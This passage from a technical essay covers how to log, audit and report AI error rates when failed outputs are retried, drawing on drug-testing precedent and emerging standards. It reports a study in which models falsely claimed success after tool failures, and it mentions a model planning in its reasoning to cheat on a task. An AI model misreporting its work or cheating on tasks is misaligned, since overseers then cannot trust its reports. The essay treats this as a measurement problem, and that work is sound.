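The boundary works less well when users can adjust the reasoning. Claude 4 lets them switch extended thinking off, and the answers they then get may contain mistakes that the model would otherwise have caught. An error rate measured with thinking on doesn't apply to those answers, so a first-attempt error rate should be reported with the effort setting.

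Agents are a bigger problem for this definition. A coding agent runs tests as it works, and those tests are outside the model, so a literal reading would end the first attempt at the first test run. A SWE-bench run of 100 steps might then contain dozens of attempts. It makes more sense to count a check only when other software, not the model, decides whether to accept the output. But a developer can then lower the first-attempt error rate by giving the agent the validator as a tool and telling it to run it before answering, so the rate is comparable only between agents with the same tools.

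Sometimes only the vendor can distinguish a first attempt from a final output. If a product samples several answers within a single API call and returns the one that a scoring model scores highest, an outside evaluator will see one output per request and may reasonably mistake it for a first attempt.

Some requests, including many that Fable 5's classifiers stop, produce no first attempt that an evaluator could mark right or wrong, so they need their own category.

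An error rate that starts counting at the first output may also miss plans that a safety assessor would want to know about. If a model plans in its reasoning to cheat on a task and then drops the plan, its first output is clean and the plan is not counted as an error.

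## What to log and how to estimate the rates

All the error rates described so far can come from a single log, provided it has a row for every attempt, including the discarded ones. Each row needs these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Request ID and attempt number | To link retries to their request and find the first attempts |
| Model, version and settings | To separate models and notice when one changes |
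| Full output | To judge later whether the attempt was right |
| Checker version and verdict | To count flags and tell a change in the checker from a change in the model |
| Every reason for the flag | To divide errors by type |
| Feedback sent to the model | To tell a fresh attempt from a guided one |
| Fallback used, and why | To credit each answer to the model that wrote it |
| Final disposition of the request | To separate delivered, refused and exhausted requests |
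| Tokens and time | To calculate cost and delay |

Crashes belong in the log as well, as they do in Inspect's.

The log needs the date of each call as well as the model's name, because the name often doesn't identify the version. In his study of format retries, Verma could tie only three of his nine models to a dated version. For the other six, the vendor's API returned only a general name.

Developers will be most tempted to leave out the full output, but it is the only field that lets them correct a mistake in the checking later. Verma needed the stored outputs to sort all his failures by type again after fixing a fault in the sorting program, and to find the errors hidden beneath code fences.

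### Why the software should write the log

The software that runs the loop should write the log, because models' accounts of their own failures are unreliable. The model's context may not include earlier attempts, since a retry that starts again from the original prompt leaves them out.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. An attachment was missing, for example, or a test run had crashed, and the model could see this. Human raters then counted how often the model claimed a success that it had no evidence for. The researchers compared a plain request for an accurate and helpful answer, an added instruction not to make unsupported claims, and a form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action:

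| Replies claiming a false success | Plain request | Added instruction | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The 22.8% overstates the problem in ordinary use, because many of the prompts put pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested, false claims were close to zero when the prompt was neutral and reached 85.0% when it forced a choice. Most tasks also had only one step, so the study provides little evidence about long agent runs. The form seems a good way to tell users about a failure, but in a log even a 0.8% rate of false reports is avoidable, because the software can directly record which attempts failed the check.

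### Why reading delivered outputs is not enough

An auditor who reads only delivered outputs can estimate the delivered error rate but can't infer the first-attempt error rate from it. The two systems compared earlier both had a delivered error rate of 2.29%, although one was wrong on 10% of first attempts and the other on 30%. Reading more of their delivered outputs would only make the estimate of the delivered error rate more precise.

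Knowing the flag rate narrows the first-attempt error rate to a range, but the range can be wide. Suppose the checker flags 12.5% of first attempts, and 2.25% of the accepted ones are wrong. If every flag is a false alarm, the first-attempt error rate is 2.0%. If every flagged attempt is wrong, it is 14.5%. To narrow this range, someone has to read flagged attempts, so the system must save them.

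### Auditing flagged and accepted attempts separately

The best estimate comes from two random samples, one of flagged first attempts and one of accepted first attempts:

first-attempt error rate = flag rate × share wrong among flagged first attempts + (1 − flag rate) × share wrong among accepted ones

Take a system that receives 10,000 requests and flags 1,250 of the first attempts. Auditors read 200 of the flagged attempts and find 128 wrong (64%). They read 400 of the accepted ones and find 9 wrong (2.25%). The estimate is

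0.125 × 64% + 0.875 × 2.25% = 8.0% + 2.0% = 10.0%

Each sample adds to the uncertainty in proportion to the square of its weight:

variance = 0.125² × 0.64 × 0.36 / 200 + 0.875² × 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 400 = 0.000018 + 0.000042 = 0.00006

The square root of this is 0.78 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 11.5%.

About 70% of the variance comes from the accepted attempts, even though only nine were wrong, because they represent seven eighths of the requests. Reading more accepted attempts than flagged ones therefore makes the estimate more precise, and 400 accepted and 200 flagged is close to the best split of 600 readings. A single random sample of first attempts would need about 1,500 readings to be equally precise.

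The flagged sample has to come from all flagged first attempts, including those whose requests later received a good answer. If auditors read only the first attempts of requests that ran out of attempts, they would see mostly hard requests and overestimate the error rate.

The audit also measures the checker's accuracy. Of the 10,000 first attempts, about 997 were wrong, and the checker flagged 800 of them, a catch rate of 80%. It also flagged 450 of the 9,003 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 5%.

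Auditors should not see the checker's verdict, because it may sway them. Verma labeled 144 failed outputs with his program's label visible and agreed with it 97.2% of the time. When he labeled another 100 with the label hidden, he agreed 69% of the time. The two samples differed in other ways, so the visible label may not explain the whole gap.

Verma found no case among the 31 disagreements where the program had misapplied its rules. In 18 of them, he had been unable to confirm by eye that a text was too long. Software should count the characters, which leaves people to judge what the text says.

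### When only the checker's accuracy is known

Sometimes nobody has kept the flagged attempts, but the checker's catch rate s and false alarm rate f are known from separate tests. The formula for the flag rate given at the start, q = es + (1 − e)f, can then be solved for the error rate:

e = (q − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (12.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 10%.

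The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated first-attempt error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 5% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 3% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 8% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 13% | −0.7% |

Overstating the catch rate by ten points lowers the estimate by 1.2 points. Overstating the false alarm rate by three points lowers it by almost four points, because most attempts are correct and false alarms make up a large share of the flags. A negative estimate means at least one input is wrong or chance has pushed the flag rate below the false alarm rate.

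The correction is therefore least useful when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the flag rate will be 5.075%, and nearly all flags will be false alarms. An analyst who puts the false alarm rate at 4.9% instead of 5% will estimate an error rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. The correction also becomes unstable as the catch rate approaches the false alarm rate. When the two are equal, it cannot be computed, because flags carry no information about errors.

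The checker's accuracy figures can also come from the wrong setting, such as tests on a different model. Anthropic's browser results showed that such tests are a poor guide.

Even with figures from the right setting, the correction is less precise than an audit. If the catch rate came from 200 wrong outputs and the false alarm rate from 400 correct ones, the 95% interval would be about 7.2% to 12.8%, nearly twice as wide as the audit's interval for the same number of labeled outputs.

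Finally, q has to be the flag rate on first attempts. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests and no cap, the checker flags 20.7% of all attempts. Using that as q in the formula gives the per-attempt failure rate of 20.9% instead of the first-attempt error rate.

### Resampling whole requests

Analysts usually use the bootstrap to get an interval for a more complicated rate. They draw a new data set of the same size at random from the old one, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the rate. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

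Each draw from a log with retries has to take a request with all its attempts, because attempts at the same request are not independent. A hard request tends to fail repeatedly, and a retry happens only when an earlier attempt has failed.

Verma resampled whole questions in this way. His intervals differ from those that come from treating every attempt as independent, and not always in the same direction:

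| | Per-attempt failure rate | If attempts were independent | Resampling whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 9.3% to 18.0% | 8.0% to 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 63.5% to 68.6% | 64.9% to 67.3% |

Assuming independence makes the interval too narrow for GPT-4o mini, as expected if some questions cause several failures, but about twice as wide as it should be for Haiku. Verma explains that every failure also adds an attempt, so the counts of failures and attempts rise together and their ratio varies less from question to question.

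Engineers at the job site Indeed tested several forms of the bootstrap on simulated data in which a model answers each input several times. When they resampled inputs and kept all the runs of each, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. When they also resampled the runs within each input, the intervals were too wide and contained the true accuracy about 99% of the time. The simulated runs were independent for any given input, but retries are not, so this is only indirect evidence about retry loops. Resampling whole requests does, however, preserve any dependence between their attempts.

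The same caution applies to benchmarks that run each question several times. Indeed shows that running every question k times multiplies the width of the interval by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

where ρ measures how strongly the results for one question resemble each other. With five runs and ρ = 0.025, the interval shrinks to 47% of its original width. With ρ = 0.9, it shrinks only to 96%. Indeed found values from about 0 to 0.9 on real benchmark questions, so five runs of 500 questions can be worth little more than one.

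The bootstrap fails when the log contains no errors, because every resampled data set also has none and the interval has zero width. In that case, the upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of independent requests is better.

### A model report

Suppose the system in the audit example receives the earlier mix of 90% easy and 10% hard requests and has a cap of three. The third attempt goes to a fallback model that, to keep the arithmetic simple, makes the same errors as the first model. Every attempt costs two cents. In addition to the 600 first attempts, the auditors read 200 of the 953 outputs that the checker accepted after a retry, and find 39 wrong. The report could look like this:

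| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 |
| Attempt cap | 3, set before the test |
| First-attempt error rate | 10.0% (95% interval 8.5% to 11.5%) |
| First attempts flagged | 1,250 (12.5%) |
| Attempts, including retries | 11,730 |
| Flags, including retries | 2,027 |
| Requests sent to the fallback model | 480, of which 183 received an answer |
| Exhausted requests | 297 (3.0%) |
| Outputs delivered | 9,703 |
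| Delivered error rate | 3.9% (95% interval 2.5% to 5.4%) |
| Cost | $234.60, or 2.3 cents per request |

The delivered error rate again combines two samples. About 2.25% of the 8,750 outputs accepted on the first attempt and 19.5% of the 953 accepted later are wrong, for a total of 383 wrong outputs.

Readers can recombine these figures to suit their needs. Someone who counts an unanswered request as a failure can add the 297 exhausted requests to the 383 wrong outputs to get a failure rate of 6.8%. Someone deciding whether to retry at all can see that the retries produced about 767 right answers and 186 wrong ones.

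A real report should also give the dates, the versions of the model and the checker, and the same rates for each important type of request. Requests that a filter stops before the model writes anything should have their own row and not count toward the first-attempt error rate.

### A precedent from drug testing

Drug makers have long faced a similar temptation to repeat a failed test and keep only the passing result. The industry calls a test result outside the permitted range an out-of-specification result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, of mishandling such results, and the case went to court.

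In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that a firm must investigate a failed result before it retests, and that its written procedure must specify when testing ends. When a chemical test failed without explanation, Barr's practice was to retest twice, average all three results and release the batch if the average passed. The court rejected this fixed rule, partly because an average hides the variation between results.

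One batch of aspirin with codeine shows why the first result matters. Of the first ten tablets Barr tested, one had a codeine value of 64.8, below the minimum of 75 for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, found them all within limits and released the batch. The court ordered a recall because Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. In all, Barr had to recall batches of seven medicines, but the judge refused to order a temporary shutdown of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993).

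The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) sets out similar principles. The guidance isn't binding, but it cites regulations that are. It uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. Firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. They must keep the original data even when they find a laboratory error. If they find no error, they should report every result, passing or not.

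The guidance also shows how an average can mislead. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% have the same average as results of 80%, 85% and 105%: 90%, the bottom of a permitted range of 90% to 110%. The first set suggests a product slightly below strength, while the second suggests that something is wrong with the product or the test.

In both texts, one bad result does not prove that the batch is bad. The court called the government's position extreme because it would have rejected a batch over a single bad tablet in a million. In an FDA example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm may release the batch if a thorough investigation supports that decision.

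The comparison with AI systems is imperfect because a retest measures the same material again, whereas regeneration produces a new answer, which can be good even if the first was bad. Rerunning a crashed sample and keeping only the last result, as evaluation software does, is closer to retesting. Regeneration is more like rejecting a batch and making another, which drug makers may do.

Even then, the rejected batch has to stay in the record. The New Jersey court required firms that use past production to show that a manufacturing process is reliable to include every batch the process made in the period, with documented exceptions for problems such as operator error. It considered a failure rate of 10% or more a reason to revise the process. The quality of a batch is separate from the reliability of the process, much as the delivered error rate is separate from the first-attempt error rate.

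According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a later court order went further and required Barr to send the FDA all out-of-specification results for drugs it wanted to reintroduce, except results clearly due to laboratory error.

### Standards for AI evaluation

AI evaluation has no equally settled tradition, and several documents that could establish one were still drafts in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". It concerns a draft called AI 800-2, which offers voluntary practices for running benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from evaluators and people who use their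 reports, such as procurement specialists. It is not yet clear how the final versions will treat regenerated outputs.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical methods, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may "conflate different notions of system performance". Presenting a delivered error rate as a first-attempt error rate would be a clear example.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to decide in advance what they want to measure and to design a protocol that covers how they query the model and score its outputs. A retry policy would fit naturally into such a protocol. If evaluators change the protocol between runs, they should document each change and its effect on the results. The document doesn't cover tests of agents and safeguards, where regeneration and filtering matter a great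 deal.

Logging standards are further along. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Both are relevant to the EU AI Act's logging requirements. The international standard covers requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Under the European draft, developers use risk management to identify which events to log, according to the German engineering association VDE.

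But a company could log every discarded attempt, as required, and still publish only its delivered error rate, because a requirement to log attempts doesn't specify how to count them. For now, readers have to look for the retry policy in each evaluator's notes, and shouldn't assume that two published rates follow the same convention.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping discarded outputs. They may contain personal information from the user's request, and the user has no use for them. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the full text of only a random sample and deleting the text of the rest, but not their other logged fields. The audits in the model report needed 800 outputs, about 7% of all attempts. The developer can delete the sampled texts too once the auditors have recorded their judgements.

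Keeping only a sample makes later corrections like Verma's impossible for the deleted outputs. It would also lose most rare but serious errors, since the sample includes only 16% of the flagged first attempts. Developers should therefore keep every output that the checker flags as potentially dangerous, and apply tighter access rules to those outputs.

Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. A thousand tokens of English take up about four kilobytes, so 11,730 attempts of that length would need around 47 megabytes. Agent runs can be a thousand times longer and may include images or copies of whole projects, but random sampling also reduces the storage they need.

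Companies may also worry about trade secrets. Discarded outputs could reveal their prompts or help a competitor train a model, and detailed reasons for flags could help attackers get around a filter. A company can still publish the counts in the model report, which contain no outputs, and give an auditor confidential access to the raw data. The court in Barr's case, for instance, ordered the company to give the government its raw data but did not require it to publish them. Barr had submitted studies of its test methods without the underlying measurements, so the government could not evaluate them.
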